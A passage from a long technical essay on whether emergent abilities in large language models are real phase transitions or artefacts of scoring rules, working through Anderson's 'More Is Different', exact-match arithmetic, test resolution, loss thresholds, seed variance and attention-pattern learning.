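| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | infinite |

In chains of ten generations, the total rises gently from 6.5 to 15.9 as z passes one, with no sign of a threshold. In chains of a hundred generations, the same change in z multiplies the total by almost 14,000. Small systems can therefore hide a transition that dominates large ones, and to that extent Wei and colleagues cite the theory correctly.

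Steinhardt's uranium example follows the same arithmetic. Packing more uranium together lets fewer neutrons escape, which raises z, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction sustains itself once z reaches one. Physicists can calculate the critical amount from measurements on neutrons and nuclei, so this famous example of "more is different" can be derived fairly directly from its parts.

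Luu also describes an application to search, in which a program explores a tree with b branches at every junction. A rule of thumb discards most of the wrong branches but keeps each wrong branch with probability p, and z is b × p. With ten branches and p at 5%, the program examines about 1.5 junctions per level of the tree. At 9%, it examines about five. At 10% or more, the number per level grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. A slightly worse rule of thumb can therefore make a manageable search unmanageable.

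The prediction soon had a test. Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, simulated a method that AI programs and psychological models of memory used for finding related items. Each item is a node in a network. The program activates one node, and at every step each node passes some activity to its neighbours and loses some. If α is the fraction passed on, γ the fraction lost and c the fresh activity supplied at each step, the total S changes as follows, provided that every active node has a neighbour:

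S(next step) = c + (1 − γ + α) × S(this step)

When α is smaller than γ, the total settles at c/(γ − α), which is 5c when α is 0.4 and γ is 0.6, and 25c when α is 0.48 and γ is 0.52. Once α reaches γ, the total never settles.

Shrager and colleagues ran 25 trials of each experiment on randomly linked networks of only 100 nodes. Total activity began to grow suddenly where α equalled γ, as the theory predicted. In other runs they varied the number of links from 20 to 100. They expected a transition at 50 links, an average of one per node, where activity should start to reach distant parts of the network. The fraction of active nodes rose smoothly because the network was small, but its variation from trial to trial, relative to the average, peaked near 50 links. They could find the transition in a small system because they knew from the theory where to look and which quantity to measure.

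Huberman and Hogg's work fits awkwardly with the definition that cites it. They wrote that for very large models "their overall qualitative features can be determined with surprising degrees of accuracy", as quoted in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*. Their transitions would surprise someone who extrapolated from small networks without a theory, but Huberman and Hogg had a theory. Luu did not find the results very surprising even for 1987, since similar models in physics and mathematics were already known to have phase transitions.

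Size also plays a different role. In these models, the transition happens when a ratio or an average passes one, and the size of the system affects only how sharp the transition looks, as it does in a magnet or a kettle. The scaling curves of 2022 instead plot performance against size itself. A neural network's parameters are largely the strengths of its links, so its parameter count is roughly a count of links. But each unit in even a small language model has hundreds of connections, far more than the single link per node at which the 1987 networks changed, and no known critical value of connectivity corresponds to the 13 billion parameters at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers.

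Huberman and Hogg's theory is closer to Anderson's laws than Wei and colleagues' use of it is. It has variables that describe the whole network, such as the average number of links. According to Shrager and colleagues, the pattern of connections dominates the behaviour of large systems "irrespective of local computational details", which is close to the insensitivity that Laughlin and Pines emphasised. But the thresholds follow from the local rules in a line or two of algebra, so they do not illustrate Anderson's point about how hard such derivations are. The language-model papers adopted the theory's word for the sudden change without the variables that made it predictable.

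### Anderson in the papers that followed

Some later authors did note that Anderson wanted new laws. Berti and colleagues credit him with calling for alternative laws that describe how complex systems behave as wholes, but their quotation from the essay stops at the word "research", just before he says that this research is as fundamental as any other. They think his definition holds for language models, and suggest in a footnote that orders of magnitude of parameters and training compute can be treated as his levels of complexity.

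That suggestion changes what a level is. In Anderson's hierarchy, the objects of one science are typically built from those of the science below, as cells are from molecules. A model with 175 billion parameters does not contain one with 13 billion as a component. Both are networks of the same kind, and researchers describe them in the same terms. If every tenfold increase in size made a new level, a large crystal would be on a higher level than a small one of the same salt. Elsewhere the survey, following a group of complexity scientists, says that a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote.

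Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also keep the idea that each level needs its own theories. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and looked for sudden changes in its vocabulary during training. They write that Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" that large neural networks may reorganise abruptly. The expectation is consistent with the essay but, for the reasons above, not supported by it. Hong and Hong also repeat a warning from a review of the statistical mechanics of deep learning that "phase transition" is a metaphor there, because training happens far from thermal equilibrium. They describe Huberman and Hogg's paper as a study of how problems become hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones, which does not match the branching model and the spreading activation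 that Luu and Shrager and colleagues describe.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) says the insight of "More Is Different" is that quantitative changes in a system can lead to qualitative changes in behaviour, in wording almost identical to that of Wei and colleagues. It also quotes Anderson as giving a two-part definition of "emergent abilities for complex systems", but his essay contains no such sentence. The quoted words nearly match a paraphrase of Anderson in Berti and colleagues' survey.

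Shu and colleagues do, however, use a limit, as Anderson did. They let the amount of data, the number of parameters and the number of training steps all go to infinity, and say that intelligence emerges only if performance approaches a definite value. For Anderson, a steep change becomes perfectly sharp in the infinite limit. In Shu and colleagues' theory, performance approaches its limiting value gradually, and scaling laws describe how fast. Whether a model family has such a value depends on the design of its layers. On their account, networks built like GPT-2 have one but networks built like GPT-1 do not. They set aside broken symmetry, the only mechanism Anderson worked out in detail, because it rests on a specific "material basis".

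Critics of the jumps cite the essay as readily as believers do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) opens with Anderson and presents him as arguing that more complex systems may have new properties that nobody could predict even from precise knowledge of their microscopic details. Berti and colleagues later introduced him in nearly the same terms. This description is closer to Anderson than the Marx formula is, because it contrasts a system with its parts. However, he more often called it extremely difficult than impossible to derive a system's properties from those of its parts.

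Schaeffer and colleagues then turn to language models and change what is being predicted. They combine the definition from Wei and colleagues with another team's remark that performance on a specific task can "emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale", and extract two defining properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Both now describe a curve of scores against model size. They argue that the scoring rule produces most of the sharpness. In Steinhardt's terms, this is an objection to phase transitions, and an ability that grew smoothly from nothing to mastery could still be emergent.

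## How a scoring rule can create a threshold

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sharp jumps can result from how researchers score answers. The arithmetic results of 2022 were scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Under that rule, a model that gets four digits right in a five-digit sum scores no better than one that writes nonsense. A model can therefore improve steadily at parts of an answer for a long time before its score rises above zero. The model size at which the score starts to rise is a metric threshold. Gradual progress first shows up in the score at that size, even if nothing special happens inside the model there.

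### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer is k tokens long. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pᵏ. For a five-token answer, this gives:

| Probability of each token being right (p) | Probability of the whole answer being right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
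|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The average number of wrong tokens falls by one each time.

To turn this into a scaling curve, one needs to know how p changes with the size of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability,

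p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a))

Here a sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the size at which it equals one, which corresponds to a p of 0.37. Raising p to the power k gives the exact-match score:

score = exp(−k × (N/c)^(−a))

The score reaches one half when k × (N/c)^(−a) equals ln 2, that is, at

N = c × (k/ln 2)^(1/a)

Replacing c with c × k^(1/a) in the formula for a single token gives exactly the formula for k tokens. The two curves therefore have the same shape, and the longer answer needs a model k^(1/a) times as large to reach any given score. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying N by a constant slides the curve to the right without making it steeper. With a = 0.5, going from one token to five moves the midpoint 25-fold:

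| Size of model (N/c) | Score on a one-token answer | Score on a five-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |
| 25 | 82% | 37% |
| 125 | 91% | 64% |
| 625 | 96% | 82% |

The five-token column has the same values as the one-token column, shifted down two rows. For answers of any length, a model has to grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a) to raise its score from 10% to 90%, which is about 480-fold at a = 0.5 and 22-fold at a = 1. A researcher whose smallest model has c parameters would see that its score on the one-token task had already begun to rise, while the same model would seem to lack the ability on the five-token task.

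*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, plots the chance that k coins all come up heads against the chance p for a single coin. These curves do get steeper as k grows. The chance of all heads rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.10 to 0.90 for one coin, and from 0.63 to 0.98 for five. The two results agree because the same gain in p takes more growth in the model as p nears 1. Under the power law, raising p from 0.63 to 0.98 takes as much growth as raising it from 0.10 to 0.90.

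If exact match only shifts the curve, the steepness must come from a, the rate at which a model improves on the tokens of the answer. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check, because minus the logarithm of an exact-match score should fall as a power of N. That value is 4.7 at 6.7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 175 billion, which gives a = 0.97 for the first step and a = 0.93 for the second. One curve with a close to 1 fits the three largest models well, though three points are a weak test of a formula with two adjustable numbers. The same curve predicts about 0.001% for the 2.7-billion model, which scored 0.75%, or 15 problems out of 2,000. A model that got the first digit of a three-digit answer right and guessed the other two would succeed about once in a hundred tries, so luck may account for the smaller models' scores. The scoring rule can explain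 why the rise comes late, but not why GPT-3 improved so quickly at these sums.

The formula also assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A missed carry, for instance, can make two digits wrong at once. When mistakes cluster in this way, more whole answers are right than pᵏ predicts. It further assumes that the model samples each token according to its probabilities. If the model always writes the most probable token instead, a small change in probability can turn a wrong token into a right one.

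Any pass mark can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model of scale s as having an underlying continuous score Z, while a test reports only the probability that Z exceeds some cut-off τ. Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

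### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models that the public could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one.

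Under exact match, scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, they improved gradually from each model to the next, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. The formula predicts this too, because the average edit distance is about k(1 − p), which is the single-token curve turned upside down and multiplied by k. Switching from exact match to edit distance therefore undoes the shift to the right. With a = 0.5 and five tokens, the middle of the curve moves to models 25 times smaller.

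The experiment shows that the smaller models' answers were already getting closer to the right ones while their exact-match scores hardly moved. It is weaker evidence that the improvement is smooth over the whole range, because it tested only four models and could have missed a change in the rate of improvement between them. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, and the experiment did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, at which GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums had begun to climb.

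Edit distance is also an odd measure of skill at arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), that the idea is to ask how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 378, then 978 and 379 are both one token off, though only 379 is close to the sum. A model could also reduce its edit distance just by learning how many digits an answer should have, so some of the early progress may be at something easier than addition.

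### Test sets too small to show low scores

A model cannot score between zero and 1% on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues call the reciprocal of the number of questions the test's resolution, and they identify coarse resolution as the second source of apparent jumps. In the example above, a model with c parameters gets a five-token answer right 0.7% of the time. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about half the time, and a reader would then conclude that it could not do the task.

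They therefore generated more test questions for the two arithmetic tasks and kept exact match as the scoring rule. Every GPT-3 model then scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as pᵏ predicts. This supports the account better than changing the metric does, because exact match is the score that had seemed to jump.

Some published tests are far too small for this purpose. Wei and colleagues note that one of the six BIG-Bench tasks they examined closely, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so one answer changes the score by three points. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, looked for jumps on three programming tasks in models of 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters and found none. In their worked example, on 100 bugs to fix, the four models scored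 0, 0, 0 and 1% under exact match. A model that fixes none of the 100 bugs could still have a true success rate of nearly 3%, so these scores are compatible with steady progress, no progress or a small jump. Their method could not have found a jump in this example, because it reports emergence only when scores differ from a straight line by more than 0.10 on average, and these scores all lie between 0 and 0.01.

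In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured very low success rates without writing more questions. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly until one or two answers passed or it reached a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. The score was the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of about one in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

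Hu and colleagues derived the same formula for the score as Schaeffer and colleagues, and tested it without relying on how a curve looks. If the formula holds, a plot of ln(−ln score) against ln N is a straight line with slope −a. They found nearly straight lines for a code-writing test and for Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues had listed as emerging only with PaLM. They also used the smaller models to predict the 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on the code test to within 0.05%. The method works only where blind guessing scores about zero, which excludes multiple-choice tests. On some other tasks, progress sped up at larger sizes in a way the formula cannot reproduce.

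### The survey of BIG-Bench and the vision experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other model families with reported jumps, such as PaLM and Gopher, at the time, so they used published BIG-Bench results to check whether jumps went with particular tasks or particular scoring rules. They measured jumps with the BIG-Bench project's emergence score, which is the difference between the best and worst results in a model family divided by the typical change from one model to the next. The score is negative if the worst result came from the larger model. A family that improves by 10 points at each of four steps has an emergence score of 4, while one with results of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 50% has a score of 50.

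"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that at most five of the 39 scoring rules preferred by BIG-Bench tasks showed any possible emergence. The paper then examined a list of emergent tasks that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. All of these appeared under just four rules, and more than 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The paper argued that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable rule.

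The 92% is hard to interpret because the scoring rule depends on the task. A multiple-choice test naturally has a multiple-choice grade. If those two rules were also the most common among tasks that improve smoothly, the 92% would be weak evidence about what causes jumps. The emergence score also ignores differences in model size, so a big size gap between two models raises it.

The LaMDA comparison avoids the first problem because it keeps the task and the models fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right one. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade on the question goes from zero to one, but the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to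 0.24.

They also argued that across many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, a few curves will appear to jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.

For their last analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. According to Stanford HAI, vision researchers do not use the harsh scoring rules common in language research. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that squeeze a picture through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. As the researchers widened that layer, the average error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.003, the score stayed low and then rose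 abruptly.

In two other experiments, networks identified handwritten characters and got credit only when they classified every image in a group correctly. A network that classifies 90% of images correctly gets all ten images in a group right about 35% of the time, and one that classifies 99% correctly gets all ten right about 90% of the time. The resulting curves resembled published curves for emergent abilities, including the one for MMLU.

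The vision experiments prove that the choice of scoring rule alone can produce a jump. They cannot show that a scoring rule produced any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim on this point. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some" and added that large language models may still display emergent abilities.

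### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had written a year earlier that scoring long answers by exact match might disguise steady gains as emergence. They also found that the loss fell on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed near chance, which fits that explanation. Both sides therefore agreed before the dispute began that a model can improve while its score stays flat.

They nevertheless called the explanation incomplete, because scores also jump on classification tests such as MMLU and Word in Context. Each answer on these tests is a single choice, so the pᵏ effect, which depends on long answers, can't explain the jump.

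As the Brier example shows, multiple-choice grade still has a cut-off, so the grade on a single question jumps. A whole test averages many questions, and if these cross the cut-off at different model sizes, the average rises smoothly. The average jumps only if many questions cross at around the same size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) gives some evidence of when that happens by comparing six BIG-Bench tasks where performance rose suddenly with twelve where it rose steadily. On the first six, accuracy rose sharply once the model's perplexity on ordinary text fell below 8. At that point, models of 30 and 175 billion parameters began to give the right options clearly higher probability than the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues saw the same split in LaMDA. Before the split, the models were getting better at predicting right and wrong options alike, which lowers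 the loss without helping them choose.

Some of the critics later showed how much the choice of score matters. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's result and its training compute. On the science benchmark ARC Challenge, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log probability of the right option. It was that high for only about 40% when they used the option's probability divided by the total for all the options. Using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

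Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right option from 0.010 to 0.020, while its probability for a wrong one rises from 0.008 to 0.025. The loss on the right answer improves, but the model switches to the wrong one. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, hardly helped with this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options. A smooth scoring rule can therefore remove an apparent jump on a multiple-choice test without making the result on each question easy to forecast from compute.

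### When only the whole answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts the arithmetic but denies that it matters, because a person who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he considers partial credit for it arbitrary and of little use. He thinks a smooth substitute for exact match would be important if it let researchers predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Hu and colleagues also rejected the change of metric, because it does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about, but they accepted the point about resolution. Their forecast for the code test partly meets Wei's condition, over a modest range of model sizes.

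Barak connects the scores to longer tasks, where reasoning often takes many steps in sequence and one wrong step can send the rest off course. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred independent steps correctly 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. He adds that people often do not know how to break a task into simpler parts until they have solved it, so they may not be able to predict which tasks the next model will manage, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

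These objections show that the jump in usefulness can be real even if the jump in ability is not. Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and knew of no studies on whether people judge answers in an all-or-nothing way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the choice of metric as partly a question of what counts as mastering the task. But usefulness also depends on the user. If a model writes correct code 5% of the time, a programmer who can check the code automatically can ask for twenty attempts and has about a 64% chance of getting at least one that works, assuming the attempts are independent. The same model is of little use to someone who has to trust its first attempt.

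The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that the account does not explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. For exact match, the formula gives a partial answer if a and c are already known for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since some jumps also appear under continuous measures.

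### A threshold that follows from a definition

Where this account holds, a threshold depends on both the models and the test. In the midpoint c × (k/ln 2)^(1/a), a and c describe how a family of models improves on the tokens of the answer, and k describes the test. Using longer sums in the test can therefore raise the threshold without changing any model.

Setting the threshold at a score of one half is also a choice. With five tokens and a = 0.5, the score passes 10% at about 5c parameters, 50% at 52c and 90% at about 2,250c. A researcher could say the ability emerges at any of these sizes, and the smooth law for single tokens gives no reason to prefer one.

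On this account, the fact that GPT-3 begins to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters follows in two lines of algebra from a scaling law and a marking rule, so it is not a new regularity. Anderson's laws, by contrast, were supposed to be extremely hard to derive from the level below. A quantity defined from smaller ones can still appear in further laws, as pressure does. Physicists define it from the motions of molecules, and a law connects it to volume and temperature. But if the formula fully explains the exact-match threshold, the threshold only restates the scaling law for tokens in the units of a particular test.

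## Jumps that remain when the metric is smooth

Some jumps remain even under measures that reward small improvements, so scoring rules do not cause all of them. Berti and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including translation between French and English, on which scores jumped even with partial credit. Since then, researchers have reported jumps in probabilities and losses, which have no pass mark. Many call these jumps phase transitions, a term with a definite, testable meaning in physics.

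### What makes a change a phase transition

A phase transition relates a control variable, which an experimenter can set, to an order parameter, a property of the whole body that responds to it. Temperature is a common control variable, and density and magnetisation are common order parameters. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps at a threshold, where both states can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, the order parameter is zero up to the threshold and then grows without a jump, and its fluctuations become very large near the threshold.

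The definition also depends on the number of parts, N. In a finite body, as in the model magnet described earlier, the change is smooth and spread over a range of the control variable, and that range shrinks to zero only in Anderson's infinite limit. When all the magnet's atoms point the same way, the outside field has to change by 2.2/N to take their average direction from −0.8 to +0.8, which is 0.22 for ten atoms and 0.0022 for a thousand. Physicists can therefore test for a transition by varying the control variable at several sizes and checking whether the change gets steeper as the size increases.

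The test also works on machines that learn. Hong and Hong trace the idea of phase transitions in neural networks partly to work on the perceptron, a single artificial neuron with N adjustable weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Suppose that it receives P random inputs with random labels. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the chance that some setting of the weights gets every label right:

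chance = 2^(1−P) × Σ C(P−1, k), summed over k from 0 to N−1

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The formula gives these chances:

| Weights (N) | 1.5 examples per weight | 2 examples per weight | 2.5 examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | under 0.1% |

The control variable is the number of examples per weight. At two examples per weight, the chance that a perceptron of any size can get every label right is one half, and the drop around that point gets steeper as N grows. The strict requirement that every label be right does not explain this pattern, because applying exact match to longer answers, as in the last section, moves the threshold, while here the threshold stays in place and sharpens.

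### A tipping point in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that jumps remain after a change of metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, about every 43 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint twelve tests and plotted the scores against its pre-training loss, whereas most earlier studies had used model size or compute.

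On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, a set of school-level mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A small test set can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. With that many, chance alone would typically move a guessing model's score of 25% by less than half a point.

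Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed a tipping point at the same loss as accuracy did. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options:

Brier score = average over questions of Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The first model's score is half the second's, although neither model's answers depend on the question. In the experiment, the Brier score improved before the tipping point, but only towards 0.75,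 the score for uniform guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in LaMDA's performance disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores were divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that on the four tasks. The smaller models' smooth improvement would then show that they became less confident in wrong answers, but not that they could pick out the right ones. The objection rests on an unconfirmed assumption about how the scores were calculated, but it is a good reason to mark the guessing level on any plot of Brier scores.

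When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the curves separated. A small model trained for long enough could therefore pass the tipping point too. If the amount of text is fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. An ability that begins to appear when the loss falls to η will then appear at

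N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

On this account, the critical sizes reported in 2022 are simply the sizes at which each family of models reached the critical loss.

Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually below the critical loss, although Berti and colleagues' summary says it "abruptly improved". With a smooth metric, the curve still has a corner, where a flat line begins to slope, but no step. A continuous phase transition would produce a corner, but in a finite system the corner is rounded, and a larger system should round it less. The three models differ 21-fold in size, yet their points are indistinguishable when plotted against loss. The experiment was not designed to measure rounding, so this is only weak evidence against a transition.

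The loss is also an awkward control variable, because it results from training and nobody sets it directly. It depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues say that losses from different collections of text are not comparable. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, which is close to the perplexity of 8 at which accuracy rose on six BIG-Bench tasks in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Berti and colleagues cite a study in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after the type of text changed.

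### Training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Their main task was addition. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

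At many sizes, the models split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. As the models got wider or deeper, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the average score and the share of successful runs (those with more than 20% accuracy) rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change when the models went from two layers to three.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose successful runs score 50% and failed ones zero. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises only from 20% to 30%, while the most common score jumps from zero to 50%. Suppose also that a laboratory trains one model at each of four sizes, at which the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. About 71% of the time it will see a clean jump, with failures at the smaller sizes and successes at the larger ones. The jump comes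 at the second size 15% of the time, at the third 34% and at the fourth 23%, so another laboratory could repeat the work and report a different threshold.

For each sum, Zhao and colleagues also recorded the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, which is zero only if the model gives every token a probability of 1. This loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities, yet the runs still formed two clusters, so the split was not due to exact-match scoring.

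They looked for the same effect in larger models without doing full training runs. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, with 80 resets for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. Their losses also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). When more than 20% of the mixture was MMLU, all 80 runs scored near or above 25%. The larger model did not split at 10%, where every run scored about 25% or better.

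A score near zero is worse than guessing, so the failed models were not producing valid answers to multiple-choice questions. This experiment therefore mostly separates models that had relearned the answer format from those that had not, and it provides little evidence about whether knowledge of law or history arrives suddenly. The resets also only approximate independent training runs, because all the copies kept most of the original model's parameters.

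Averages over many models should therefore look smooth even if each model learns suddenly. Berti and colleagues report a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six public tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. The curves on every test were continuous, with waves and occasional declines but no sharp transitions. Gains levelled off at about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. However, the models differed in training data and fine-tuning, so averaging could have hidden thresholds at different sizes. The study is good evidence against a universal critical size, but not against sudden learning in a single model.

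### How a single skill appears during training

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) examines what changes inside a network when a skill appears. The experiment used Pythia, a family of public models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then starts again from 1. After the second 8, the model should continue with 9.

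The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Late in training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run. Models of the same size learned the skill at different times. Some smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

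Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights over the earlier tokens. In the counting task, some heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on particular tokens. The researchers took the checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads with those from just after it, changing nothing else. The probability of the correct token rose most of the way to its value after the jump. Learning where to attend was therefore the main obstacle, at least for these tasks.

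They then trained small networks on an artificial task that shows why the learning is sudden. The input is 16 random binary digits. Each digit of the output is 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of three particular input digits is even or odd, and the network has to discover which three. Finding only one or two of them does not lower the loss, because the rest still change the answer half the time. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps, one each time the network learned the rule for an output digit. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right digits, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

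This jump appears in the loss that training minimises, so it cannot be an effect of the scoring rule. It comes from the task, because learning only part of the rule does not improve the score under any metric. In contrast, a model learning addition already gets some tokens right when it can add the last digits but not carry. Whether a jump remains under a smooth metric may therefore depend partly on whether the task has useful intermediate stages.

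### The small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025) reported a phase transition in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, which they trained on Shakespeare using five random seeds. They sampled text during training and counted a word as correct if it appears in the plays. Around epochs 230 to 250, the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, but the loss showed no such change.

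They also divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion,

D = variance of the counts / average count

Counts of events that happen independently at a constant rate follow a Poisson distribution, for which D is 1. D started near 1 for correct words and ended well below it, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. Hong and Hong took this switch as a sign that the model had reorganised, one that came from a continuous measure and did not depend on a pass mark.

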